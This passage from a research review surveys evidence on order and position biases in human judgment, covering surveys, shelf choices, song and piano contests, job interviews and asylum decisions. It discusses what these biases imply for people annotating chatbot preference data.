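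In the first round, scale direction affected answers on seven-point scales but not on five-point ones. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence for satisficing, because longer scales take more effort. But direction didn't affect how consistent a person's answers were between the two rounds, which they see as evidence for anchoring, because satisficing should make answers less reliable. The experiment didn't establish which explanation was right.

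Researchers can also confuse the effect of scale direction with position bias in preference annotation. If the list of grades begins with "Response 1 is much better", a tendency to choose early grades looks the same as a tendency to favour the first response. A swap test won't separate them, because the grades favouring whichever response comes first are still at the top of the scale. Researchers would also have to reverse the scale.

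### How far satisficing explains the results

The evidence for task difficulty and ability is reasonable, although studies disagree about how best to measure them. The evidence for motivation is weaker. Krosnick's review mentions a study in which order effects were no larger among people who were less certain of their opinions, had weaker feelings or thought the topic less important. The evidence on fatigue is also inconclusive. Among the Gallup experiments that followed 20 or fewer questions, the number of earlier questions had no detectable influence, and *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) found only modest and inconsistent effects of placing items late in a survey.

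Malhotra (2008), in *Completion Time and Response Order Effects in Web Surveys*, tested for satisficing more directly, using the time people took to finish a web survey as a sign of effort. Primacy was strongest among less educated people who finished quickly. This fits the theory, but respondents set their own pace, so fast and slow respondents may have differed in other ways. Krosnick and Alwin proposed telling respondents that a question needs extra concentration. Giving this instruction to a random half would be a better test of whether effort reduces the order effect.

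Memory limits are a simpler explanation for recency, since people may have forgotten the early options by the time they answer, but they can't explain primacy on a printed list, where nothing needs to be remembered. They also don't easily explain recency when there are only two short options to remember. In the telephone experiments, recency was no stronger among people aged 65 and over, whose working memory is weaker on average, than among younger people (2.07 against 2.21 points). Question difficulty increased recency more in the older group, so memory may contribute when questions are hard.

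Conversational norms could also favour later information, because people often give the background first and the main point afterwards in everyday speech. Krosnick describes experiments in which respondents gave more weight to information that came later in the introduction to a question, apparently because they assumed the researcher considered it more important. This norm may add to recency effects, but it would not explain primacy on a written page unless it worked differently there.

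Krosnick and Alwin also suggest that early options may set the standard by which people judge later ones. This could affect careful readers as well as careless ones, so it might explain some of the order effect that remains among educated people. It can also produce a contrast effect, in which a fairly good option seems worse after an excellent one and better after a poor one. The effect of order then depends on the quality of the other options as well as their positions.

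The most developed rival to satisficing theory is the cognitive elaboration model in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992). In both, people think most about the early options on a page and the late options in a spoken list. But extra thought helps an option only if the thoughts are favourable. Thinking about an implausible option produces reasons to reject it, which reverses the order effect. Krosnick accepts that this can happen, so the two accounts differ mainly in how much of the order effect they attribute to a lack of effort.

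If the model applies to preference annotation, annotators would be more likely to choose the first of two written responses when both are good and the second when both are bad. The sensation-weighting example has the opposite pattern, so comparing good pairs with bad ones would also help show which process matters more for texts.

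## Choosing among options displayed side by side

Position can matter even when every option is visible at once, as with products on a shelf or responses in columns on a screen. People look at some places sooner and for longer than others, and some items are easier to reach. A shopper may also assume that shops put their best products in a particular place.

Many experiments on this subject use identical items. With four identical items, each position would get 25% of the choices if position had no effect, so any reliable departure must come from position. Position probably matters less in preference annotation than in these experiments, because the items differ and annotators have other reasons to choose.

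### A preference for the middle

Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, checked which row supermarket shoppers had taken items from when a product filled several identical rows. With four rows, 71% of purchases came from the middle two, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People also avoided the ends when they chose a toilet cubicle or marked one of several boxes on a questionnaire.

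Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012) found a much smaller preference for the middle option with pictures. People choosing from a row of five took the central picture about 23% of the time, against 20% by chance, according to The Psychologist. People also favoured the middle when the pictures formed a column, and when they chose among five pairs of identical white socks pinned one above another.

The centre's advantage can be larger in a grid. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (Rodway, Schepman and Thoma, 2016) cites an experiment that showed people nine products on a computer screen, in three rows of three. People were 60% more likely to choose the central product than similar products elsewhere. If the other eight positions were chosen equally often, the centre got about 17% of the choices, compared with the 11% expected if position had no effect.

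### A preference for the right or the left

The best-known evidence of a preference for the right comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani). The rightmost item also had an advantage when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

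Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings case, disputes the common conclusion that people's reports about their own thinking are untrustworthy, but this doesn't affect the evidence for the position effect. Either way, asking annotators whether position influenced them is a poor way to find out.

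*The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments that retested the preference for the right and found it in only one spatial arrangement.

Nakajima and colleagues repeated Christenfeld's supermarket study in three Japanese shops and found a preference for the right instead of the middle. When a product filled two rows, shoppers took 738 items (54%) from the right row and 620 from the left. With three rows, they took 30% from the left, 34% from the middle and 36% from the right, whereas Christenfeld's shoppers had taken 52% from the middle. With four rows, the Japanese shoppers took exactly half of the items from the middle two, so those rows had no advantage.

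The Japanese researchers suspect that the hand people use affects their choice. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly to monitor them, which led people to pick items from a mock shop's shelves with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost of four rows, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. This is strong evidence that reach can produce a side preference when people pick things up, but it doesn't explain why American and Japanese shoppers behaved differently.

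### Reading direction

People may also favor options on the left of a screen. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* (2024), about 2,600 people watched a video of a staged crime and then tried to identify the culprits in several line-ups. Each line-up showed six photos in a single row, in random order, and people could also answer that no culprit was present. The leftmost photo received 1,054 of the 5,231 selections, or 20%, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. The other five positions each received between 15% and 17%.

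The researchers used a statistical model to separate recognition from guessing. Position had no detectable effect on whether people recognized a culprit, but people who were guessing chose the leftmost photo more often. In a second experiment, participants saw the photos one at a time, and those who were guessing again favored the first. This suggests that the leftmost photo has an advantage because people who read from left to right look at it first. The comparison isn't exact, because the second experiment required a separate yes-or-no answer for each photo, and the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of line-ups in which people picked more than one.

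Readers of Hebrew or Arabic would provide a more direct test. If reading direction causes the advantage, it should move to the rightmost photo for them, but if people simply pay more attention to the left side of space, it should stay on the left. Rodway and colleagues suggest that similar comparisons could help explain the preference for the middle. Right-handed people may find the right-hand item easiest to reach while their reading habits draw them to the left, which could make the middle a compromise. Testing left-handers would help separate the two influences, because for them reach and reading would both favour the left.

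### When the ends have an advantage

Dishes and drinks on restaurant menus were slightly more popular at the beginning or end of a list, both in a laboratory and among customers of a restaurant. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had expected people to prefer the middle, as she had found in multiple-choice tests. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Bar-Hillel explains that people can see a whole menu at once but have to read it one item at a time, so the first and last items have the same advantages as in a sequence. According to *Position biases in sequential location selection*, this advantage occurs mainly in vertical menus.

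People also have to read the options in a multiple-choice test, but there they favor the middle. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that people writing a single question prefer to put the correct answer in the middle, and that people guessing look for it there, both by up to 3 or 4 to 1 over the ends. Bar-Hillel compares placing and guessing the answer to hide-and-seek, where a conspicuous place is a poor place to hide.

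Test writers make a mistake when they favor the middle positions for correct answers, because this helps people who guess. If the correct answer to a four-option question is in one of the two middle positions 75% of the time, someone who knows nothing can choose a middle position and be right 37.5% of the time. With random placement, any guessing strategy would be right 25% of the time. In real tests, writers deliberately balance the positions of correct answers, which removes most of the bias.

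Ordered labels seem to contribute to people's tendency to avoid the first and last options. *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Palmer and Sauer, 2017) reports two experiments in which marking the answers with dashes or shapes instead of letters or numbers reduced this tendency.

Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, proposed that the nature of the task determines which positions do best. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* describes four kinds of task:

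| Task | Example | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an item without having to read each one | Identical packets on a shelf | Middle |
| Choosing among items one has to read | A menu | First and last |
| Competing with someone who hides or seeks | A multiple-choice test | Middle |
| Coordinating with someone else | Choosing a meeting place | A conspicuous option, often the first |

This classification resolves the conflict between the shelf and menu results. It may also explain part of the stockings result. Shoppers know that two packets of the same soup are identical, but the passers-by were looking for differences in quality and probably inspected the stockings one after another. That would explain why the last pair did well, but not why the first did poorly. The classification also only partly fits the line-up result, where the first photo had an advantage but the last did not.

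Christenfeld's experiments on routes may be another case in which people consider options in sequence. When several routes were equally long and had the same number of turns, people tended to take the first or last, and most often the last. Someone walking across a campus reaches the possible turns one at a time, even if a map shows them all together.

The Japanese supermarkets remain a clear exception to Bar-Hillel's classification, which predicts a preference for the middle there. Bar-Hillel developed the classification after seeing many of the results it explains, so those results support it less than successful predictions would. Still, the distinction between options people can take in at a glance and options they have to read seems useful for preference annotation.

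### Why the middle attracts choices

Several processes could give the middle an advantage, the simplest being where people look. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* (2022) lists several reasons why gaze tends to start near the centre of an image: photographers usually put the main subject there, the centre is a good starting point for exploring the rest, and the eyes tend to return to a central position in their sockets.

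Looking at an option more often could make people more likely to choose it. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018) models people as repeatedly comparing options and choosing one when it has won enough comparisons. Even if all the options were equally good, and so equally likely to win any comparison, an option in the centre would accumulate wins faster because people look at it, and therefore evaluate it, more often.

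Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012), in *Shining in the center*, tested the link between gaze and choice in two eye-tracking studies of brands. People tended to look first at the central brand, and they focused on it increasingly just before deciding. Only the late increase was related to choice, which counts against the idea that an item benefits merely from being seen first. But as with the survey scales, people may have looked more at the brand because they already preferred it.

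Bar-Hillel argues that shoppers favor the middle items on a shelf because they are easier to reach. These items are often closer to the shopper, and a careless grab is less likely to miss them. Rodway and colleagues object that the middle preference also occurs on screens and paper, where reach hardly matters. They add that people prefer the middle cubicles in a row of toilets even when the one on the left is closest. When Atalay and colleagues placed displays to the left or right of the participant, the middle item kept its advantage.

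Rodway and colleagues prefer an explanation by Ana Valenzuela and Priya Raghubir, who argued in 2009 that people believe the best and most popular items are placed in the centre. In their experiments, people preferred the middle option among products such as chewing gum, and the middle person in a photograph of job candidates. This belief is reasonable if shops do put popular products in the centre, but people may also apply it where position is unrelated to quality or popularity.

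If people choose the middle because they expect the best item to be there, the preference should disappear when all the items are bad. Rodway and colleagues tested this by reanalysing an experiment in which people chose one of three faces or paintings. Among good items, people chose the left 26 times, the middle 44 times and the right 27 times. Among bad items, the counts were 23, 28 and 45. Two other studies had similar results. In one, people preferred the middle only among artworks they liked. In the other, they preferred the middle when choosing the picture they liked most, but not when choosing the one they liked least.

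Neither reach nor a simple tendency to look at the centre easily explains these results. They don't fully support the belief explanation either, because it doesn't predict a preference for the right among bad items. The reanalysis also combined fewer than 200 choices from studies that weren't designed to test that explanation.

People may draw similar inferences from the layout of a survey scale. An earlier experiment found that answers shifted towards the visual middle of a scale when "don't know" and "no opinion" appeared as ordinary options at the bottom. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, repeated the experiment with eye tracking and 131 people. The extra options moved the visual middle from "about the right amount" to "too little". People looked longer at "too little", but they also looked at it most and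 chose it most often in the layouts where it wasn't in the middle. There was better evidence that people expect a scale to start at the top or left, since they looked at the options more when the order was illogical.

### Two columns and larger screens

When two responses appear in side-by-side columns, there is no middle one to prefer, and a gaze that starts at the centre of the screen lands between them. Bar-Hillel's account of reading doesn't predict which side people will choose more often either, because each response is at one end of the row. She leaves the two-option case as a question for readers.

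The 54% preference for the right in the Japanese shops probably doesn't carry over to annotation, because reach should matter little if both buttons are equally easy to click. A button closer to where the mouse usually rests could still create a similar effect. Annotators might also treat "Response 1" as the standard answer and "Response 2" as an alternative. Telling them that the responses are placed on each side at random should make this less likely.

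Reading direction is the explanation most likely to apply, since English readers usually start on the left. Researchers can use it to predict which response annotators will probably read first, but not whether being read first will help that response. Early options had an advantage in printed surveys and line-ups, but when people compared pairs of stockings, the last pair did best. De Langis and colleagues, who tested text, and Papadopoulos and colleagues, who tested images, found no overall preference for either side, so any average effect in two columns may be small.

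Layout matters more when annotators rank four or more responses. A row of images could produce a preference for the middle, because people can take in each image quickly. A vertical list of long texts is more like a menu, which would favour the first and last. A two-by-two grid has no central response, but people may still treat its rows differently. *Line-Up Image Position in Simultaneous and Sequential Line-Ups* (2020) found that, at short viewing distances, people who chose from the top row were more likely to be correct when the culprit was present, but also more likely to pick the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent.

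The instructions could matter too. If the preference for the middle depends on looking for the best item, annotators told to pick the worst response first may not show it.

Researchers who compare only the first and last positions can miss a preference for the middle. If the middle response in a row of five gets 23% of the first-place votes and the others get 19.25% each, comparing the two ends shows no difference. To detect the bias, researchers need to record where every response appeared and compare all five positions.

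## Early and late places in a series of performances

Judges at a music or skating competition see one contestant at a time. When the organisers draw the order by lot, early and late contestants should be equally good on average, so a consistent gap between their scores suggests an effect of order. Part of that effect could come from the contestants, who may perform differently when they go first.

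### Rising scores in song and skating contests

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, analysed the Eurovision Song Contest, which has used two scoring procedures over its history. In step-by-step scoring, juries mark each song as soon as it ends. In end-of-sequence scoring, they mark the songs after hearing them all. Songs performed later scored higher under both procedures. Scores also rose steadily with position at the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each skater immediately.

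Bruine de Bruin repeated the skating analysis in 2006 with more data. In these competitions, the first-round order is drawn by lot, but skaters with better first-round scores go later in the second round. Skaters who drew a late place in the first round did better in both rounds, so a late draw may raise a skater's first-round scores and, by earning a later place, the second-round scores too.

More recent song contests show the same tendency. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) analysed the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, when the organisers drew the order by lot and published the jury and public votes separately. Later songs ranked somewhat higher with the public (correlation 0.21 across 101 songs). The correlation for professional juries was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

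The evidence was clearer in New Wave, a contest for young pop singers in which 10 to 15 judges hold up their scores after each act. The final act could expect to finish about 19 points above the opening act on a ranking scale from 0 for last place to 100 for the winner, a gap of nearly three places in a field of 16. The trend weakened only slightly when the researchers left out the opening acts, so a handicap for going first doesn't explain it. But order accounted for less than 4% of the variation in rankings.

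### When the first contestant does best

Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that being tasted first was an advantage in *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest for amateur bakers. In one part of each episode, all the contestants bake the same dish and put it at a randomly assigned place on a table. The judges taste the dishes in order, without knowing who made them, and rank them all.

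According to *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025), a blog post about the research, the dish tasted first was 14 to 15 percentage points more likely than the others to finish in the top half. With ten dishes, the advantage was worth about one place. Order made no difference after the first dish, even for the last one. Reimão and colleagues found the same preference for the first dish in other countries' versions of the show. Nerves or extra effort can't be the cause, because the bakers have finished before the tasting begins.

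The same blog post describes Real Arai and Ryosuke Okazawa's study of a Japanese television contest for comedians. Ten acts drew lots for their places, and after each one, 100 members of the public voted on whether it was worth broadcasting. The first act's share of the vote was about 9% higher than that of acts in the middle, and the last act's was about 3% higher.

Tasters sometimes favour the last item rather than the first. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) examined records of 136 tastings with seven whiskies each. People rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favourite more often.

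### The calibration effect

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, offer an explanation under which an early place can either help or hurt a contestant. To convert each performance into a grade, a judge needs some idea of how good and how bad the performances will be, which the judge doesn't have at the start of a series.

Suppose an examiner gives the first student an A. If the second student is far better, the examiner has no higher grade to give, so two very different performances both get an A. An early F causes a similar problem, because it leaves no lower grade for anyone who does worse. Grades of B, C or D leave room in both directions. An examiner who wants to be consistent will therefore stay near the middle at first and use the extreme grades only after learning the range. Unkelbach and Memmert call this early avoidance of extreme grades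 the calibration effect.

An early place should therefore hurt good contestants and help poor ones. To test this, Unkelbach and three colleagues showed people recordings of real oral exams in series of six, and moved the same performances between first and fifth place. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time in fifth place and never in first. Poor ones received an F 30.6% of the time in fifth place and 22.4% in first. Professors who gave such exams showed the same pattern as students, though only 16 professors took part.

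In another experiment, German football referees judged ten fouls. Experts had chosen fouls with about a 50% chance of deserving a yellow card, a formal warning to the player. Referees who saw the fouls as a series, in the order of a match, gave a card 36.4% of the time. Those who judged each foul on its own, in random order, gave one 47.3% of the time. The difference suggests that people judge differently when they think of items as a series, but a wish to be consistent may not be the cause, since referees might also hold back cards early in a match to keep control of the game.

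Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, tested the theory more directly. Everyone rated the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good, but some people expected to rate only that one and others expected to rate eight. Of those expecting one, 12 of 21 (57%) chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 of 20 (25%) of those expecting eight. Neither group had seen an earlier performance, so the difference must come from what they expected to follow. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 61 percentage points.

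### Memory, comparison and better performances

Fading memories could also favour good contestants who appear late. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, argue that as people forget the details of an option, their impression of it drifts towards the average for its kind, so an excellent early option comes to seem less good and a terrible one less bad. People should therefore prefer the last of several good options and the first of several bad ones. They found this pattern in choices among paintings, jellybeans, faces and audition clips from the television show *American Idol*.

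Unlike calibration, which changes the grade a judge gives at the time, forgetting changes how an earlier performance seems in retrospect, so it can't explain a low mark for an opening act that has only just finished. It could still make scores rise during a contest with step-by-step scoring, because later acts would look better as judges forgot how good the earlier ones were.

Decision by sampling is another theory that makes the same prediction as calibration. In this theory, people judge an item by how many remembered examples it beats. Before the first contestant, a judge can remember only past performances, which might include one of every quality from 1 to 10. A performance worth 8 beats seven of those ten, and one worth 3 beats two. Later, the judge might instead compare them with four performances from the same day, worth 4, 5, 6 and 7. The better performance beats all four and the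 worse one beats none. Late places therefore help good performances and hurt poor ones, even if the judge does not care about consistency. The gymnastics experiment is evidence against decision by sampling as the whole explanation, since both groups had the same examples to draw on.

A simpler possibility is that people really do perform better later. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya note that later singers can watch the earlier ones, so they may try harder. Better performances could explain some or all of the rise in song and skating scores, but not the results of the exam experiment, in which judges saw the same recordings at different places in the order.

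### Japan's largest piano competition

Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, analysed about 390,000 entries in the preliminary rounds of Japan's largest piano competition, far more data than the earlier competition studies had. The entries run from 2004 to 2022, except for 2020, when the pandemic forced a cancellation. A computer draws the order, and the performers learn their places only on the day. Five judges, who know the performers only by number, mark each performance out of 10 in steps of 0.1 after it ends, but may go back and change the mark.

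The first performer scored 0.117 standard deviations lower than those who played eleventh or later. This was a difference of 0.037 marks out of 10, enough to change the result only for someone close to the pass mark. The penalty was 0.077 standard deviations for the second performer and 0.063 for the third, and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Playing last brought no advantage. The first performer's penalty was about three times as large in the advanced classes, where many performers hope to become professionals.

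Asakawa and colleagues think calibration is the most likely cause. If judges had grown harsher as they tired or as they used up the available passes, later performers would have received worse results, and they didn't. Some judges also wrote in a survey that they or their colleagues keep early marks low in case someone better comes along.

But basic calibration doesn't predict a lower average. If judges pull early marks towards the middle, good performers should lose about as much as poor ones gain. An average penalty requires judges to start from a mark below the middle, perhaps because they care most about leaving room at the top. Arai and Okazawa give a similar explanation for the comedy contest, where half the acts succeeded and the audience may have started from a vote in favour. Both accounts are plausible, but if researchers can choose the starting point after seeing the results, calibration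 can explain an advantage as easily as a penalty. Comparing how widely judges spread their early and late marks would be a better test of calibration.

Other results from the piano competition fit the theory less well. Unkelbach and Memmert expect a stronger calibration effect in longer series, but the first performer's penalty was 0.236 standard deviations in groups of nine or fewer and 0.106 in larger groups. About half the contests began with rehearsals, which didn't count but which the judges still marked. Hearing them should have given judges some idea of the range, yet the penalty for the first three places was 0.072 in contests with rehearsals and 0.078 in those without. Rehearsals made up only about a tenth of the performances at those contests, so they may have given the judges little sense of the range. The comedy contest gives calibration better support. When the programme held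 two contests in one day, the order effect was smaller in the second, after the audience had seen the range.

Many of the piano judges attributed the effect instead to strings that had not warmed up, or to their own ears not having adjusted to the hall. The researchers reply that order effects also occur when people evaluate written documents whose authors don't know their place in the series. That makes it credible that order affects judges in general, but it doesn't rule out cold strings or nervous performers in this competition.

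### Warning the judges

In 2023 the researchers tested whether telling judges about the bias would reduce it. The trial covered 231 contests over seven weekends, and the researchers randomly chose three of those weekends for the warning. Before judging began on those three weekends, the chair of the judges spent 10 to 15 minutes explaining a leaflet. It showed how much lower the first three performers had scored in past years and how the difference could affect who passed. The leaflet also linked to a five-minute video, which about a fifth of the judges watched.

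The warning had no clear overall effect. In contests without it, the first three performers scored 0.053 standard deviations lower than the others. In contests with it, the gap was 0.029 standard deviations wider, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the margin of error is taken at face value, the warning is unlikely to have removed more than about a third of the gap.

The trial was weaker than its size suggests, though. The researchers randomized only seven weekends but calculated the margin of error as if they had assigned each contest separately, which probably makes it too narrow. Many judges also worked on several weekends, and only 12.8% of the 329 surveyed had never seen the leaflet. Some of those judging without the warning had therefore probably read it earlier, which would hide part of any benefit. The penalty in the contests without the warning was smaller than the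 0.073 found for the same places in previous years, which fits this explanation but could also be chance.

In the advanced classes, the warning appeared to remove more than half of the penalty. But those classes supplied only about 2% of the marks, and the effect was not statistically significant in a separate analysis. This result is a reason to repeat the trial with advanced performers, but it is not yet good evidence that warnings work for them.

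The leaflet does seem to have changed what some judges did. About a quarter of those surveyed said they had changed the first performer's mark after hearing everyone, and all of them had received the warning. Asakawa and colleagues conclude that competitions should change their procedures, for example by correcting the scores statistically, instead of relying on judges to resist the bias.

### Scoring at the end instead

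If calibration is the problem, judges should do better when they wait until the end to give scores, because by then they know the range. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence from one experiment that this eliminates the effect. They also warn that judges have to remember every performance and probably form an opinion of each one as they watch. A judge who privately thought "average" after the first performance may not move far from that later.

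Bruine de Bruin likewise suggests that judges form their impressions one performance at a time, whatever the scoring procedure. That would explain why Eurovision scores rose with position even when juries waited until the end to give them. The *Bake Off* judges also ranked the dishes after tasting them all, and still favoured the first. Delayed scoring may reduce the calibration effect, but it doesn't reliably remove the influence of order.

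Another option is to vary the order between groups of judges. Eurovision juries vote on a dress rehearsal while the public votes on the broadcast, so Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing the order for the rehearsal. A song the jury heard early would then come late for the public, and the two biases would partly cancel out.

An annotator who rates chatbot responses one at a time also has to learn the range of quality, although rereading earlier responses should help. If the calibration effect carries over, an excellent response might get 3 out of 4 as the first item in a session and 4 as the fiftieth. A developer who converted these ratings into preferences would then record the later of two equally excellent responses as better. In pairwise comparisons, annotators might avoid "much better" at first without changing which response they prefer.

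## How the previous item changes the next judgment

Even after judges have learned the range of quality, the item they have just judged can affect how they judge the next one. If an annotator reads an excellent response and then a mediocre one, at least four processes could change the second score.

Assimilation would pull the second score towards the first, and contrast would push it away. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that random sequences even out quickly, so that tails is "due" after a run of heads. An annotator who believes this expects a weaker response after an excellent one, and that expectation can lower the second score. An annotator may also set a quota of high scores, and giving one to the first response leaves fewer for those that follow.

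| Process | Effect on the mediocre response | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Higher score | The direction of the effect |
| Contrast | Lower score | The previous item's quality matters, even among items that got the same decision |
| Gambler's fallacy | Lower score | People predict a weaker item before they see it, especially after a streak |
| Self-imposed quota | Lower score | The number of recent high scores matters, but not their order |

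### Interviews for grants and jobs

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 interviews for a German student grant and 8,000 at a consulting company. Grant evaluators usually saw twelve candidates over two days, and the company's interviewers saw three in a day. Both organisations assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots almost at random, and neither set a daily quota.

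Three evaluators assessed each candidate independently. To measure a candidate's quality, the researchers averaged the ratings from the other two evaluators, who had seen that candidate after different people.

Candidates got lower ratings when the others in their series were better, and the previous candidate affected the rating about three times as much as the average other candidate. In the grant interviews, a better previous candidate lowered the next candidate's rating about a quarter as much as an equal drop in that candidate's own quality would, and at the company nearly half as much.

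Grant evaluators voted yes on 37% of candidates, but they were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote yes right after another yes, a relative drop of 15%. At the company, where the average was 31%, the drop was about 13 points, or 40% in relative terms. Two of a candidate's three assessments could come straight after another candidate's interview, and one additional yes for either of those previous candidates cut the candidate's own chance of ultimately getting a grant or job offer by about a fifth.

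The effect was probably larger at the company because its series were shorter. In the grant interviews, the drop after a yes shrank from about 10 points for the second and third candidates to 3 points for the last three. But neither training nor experience from earlier workshops or interview days made a difference.

Candidates interviewed later also affected a candidate's rating, which suggests that evaluators adjusted their scores at the end. A quota could explain why the other candidates had some influence, but it doesn't easily explain why the previous candidate mattered so much more.

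### Why the previous candidate comes to mind

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain their results with a model of associative recall, in which people remember past experiences that resemble the present one. An evaluator compares the current candidate with a norm made up of remembered candidates. If q is a candidate's perceived quality and n is the norm, the evaluator's valuation is

V = q + σ(q − n).

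The weight σ is zero when q equals n and grows with the gap between them, because large differences attract more attention. The norm n is a weighted average of earlier candidates. Each earlier candidate's weight is their similarity to the current candidate, divided by the total similarity of all earlier candidates. Similarity depends on how close in time the interviews were, as well as on characteristics such as gender and field of study.

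For example, an evaluator interviews candidates worth 6, 6 and 9, in that order, and then another worth 6. If the most recent interview has a similarity of 3 and the other two have 1 each, the norm is (3 × 9 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 7.8, which is 1.8 above the new candidate's worth. With σ at 0.2, the new candidate loses 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 points. If the candidate worth 9 had come first, the norm would be 6.6, which is 0.6 above the new candidate's worth. The loss would then be less than 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points, because σ shrinks with the gap.

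Because the weights add up to 1, remembering one candidate more strongly means remembering the others less. Memory researchers call this interference. For instance, people's memory of where they parked fades little over time unless they have since parked somewhere else.

The grant interviews show a similar pattern. Among interviews that had ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier, the previous candidate had more influence than the one before that. Elapsed time alone can't explain this difference, but the intervening interview could. A previous yes had an effect of about 8 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate before that did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one less. The effect fell by roughly half when at least an hour separated the interviews, and almost disappeared overnight. The breaks were not random, but the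 timetable fixed most of them in advance, so this is reasonable evidence that a pause reduces the effect.

In an earlier version of the paper, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021) used the model to estimate that about 15% of grant candidates would have received a different rating if evaluators had judged everyone against the same objective norm. That estimate depends on the model being right, whereas the drop after a yes comes directly from the votes.

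Telling evaluators about the problem didn't help much. In the second half of the 2022/23 season, the grant programme's pre-interview briefing began to explain contrast effects and how to counteract them. The drop after a yes did not change detectably, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more. The programme introduced the new briefing everywhere at once, so we can only compare earlier workshops with later ones. Still, the randomized warning to piano judges also had no clear effect.

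### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found the same tendency to alternate in three other professions. One of their datasets covers 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in order of filing.

Overall, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. But many judges approve or reject almost everyone from certain countries, so order can have little effect on their decisions. Among the other judges, the drop was 3.3 points when the two cases fell on the same day and had both been started by the applicant or both by the government. It was even larger when both applicants had the same nationality, and smaller for experienced judges.

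A drop of 3.3 points changes fewer than 3.3% of decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate the share of reversed decisions as 2 × drop × a × (1 − a), where a is the overall approval rate. If a is one half, the result is 2 × 0.033 × 0.25, or about 1.7%.

In an experiment in India, the loan officers reviewed six real loan applications per session, in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had performed well. Officers who earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the drop was 23 points. For similar officers whose pay depended on accuracy, it was about 5 points. Pay for accuracy, like feedback on accuracy, is hard to arrange for matters of taste.

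Baseball umpires decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, an area defined by the rules. For pitches in the same location, they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone, where the right call was less obvious.

Quotas are a poor explanation for the asylum decisions. Compared with after two denials, judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant, but not significantly less likely after a grant followed by a denial. Each of these mixed sequences contains one grant, so a judge following a quota should treat them alike.

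Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy, partly because loan officers and umpires reacted more strongly after two identical decisions in a row. In the asylum courts, the grant rate fell 5.5 points after two grants and 3.7 points after a denial and then a grant, but the difference was not significant. The measured quality of the previous case also made no difference to judges and loan officers once the researchers controlled for the previous decision. This fits the gambler's fallacy, because if people simply expect a yes to follow a no, it shouldn't matter how good the previous case was.

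Radbruch and Schiprowski found the opposite on both points. Two yes votes in a row had no more effect than one, and the previous candidate's quality still mattered after they accounted for the vote. At the company, the previous candidate's analytical ability lowered the current candidate's analytical score more than the previous candidate's social skills did, which is consistent with evaluators comparing the two candidates' abilities. For the current candidate's social skills score, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

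The quality result from the interviews is more informative, because a poor measure of quality can make a real influence seem absent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't rule out contrast. Contrast therefore seems the better explanation for interviews, while the gambler's fallacy remains plausible for quick yes-or-no decisions such as an umpire's. A more direct test would be to ask people to predict the next item's quality before they see it. A lower prediction after a good item would be evidence of the gambler's fallacy, since contrast requires seeing both items.

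### When scores move together

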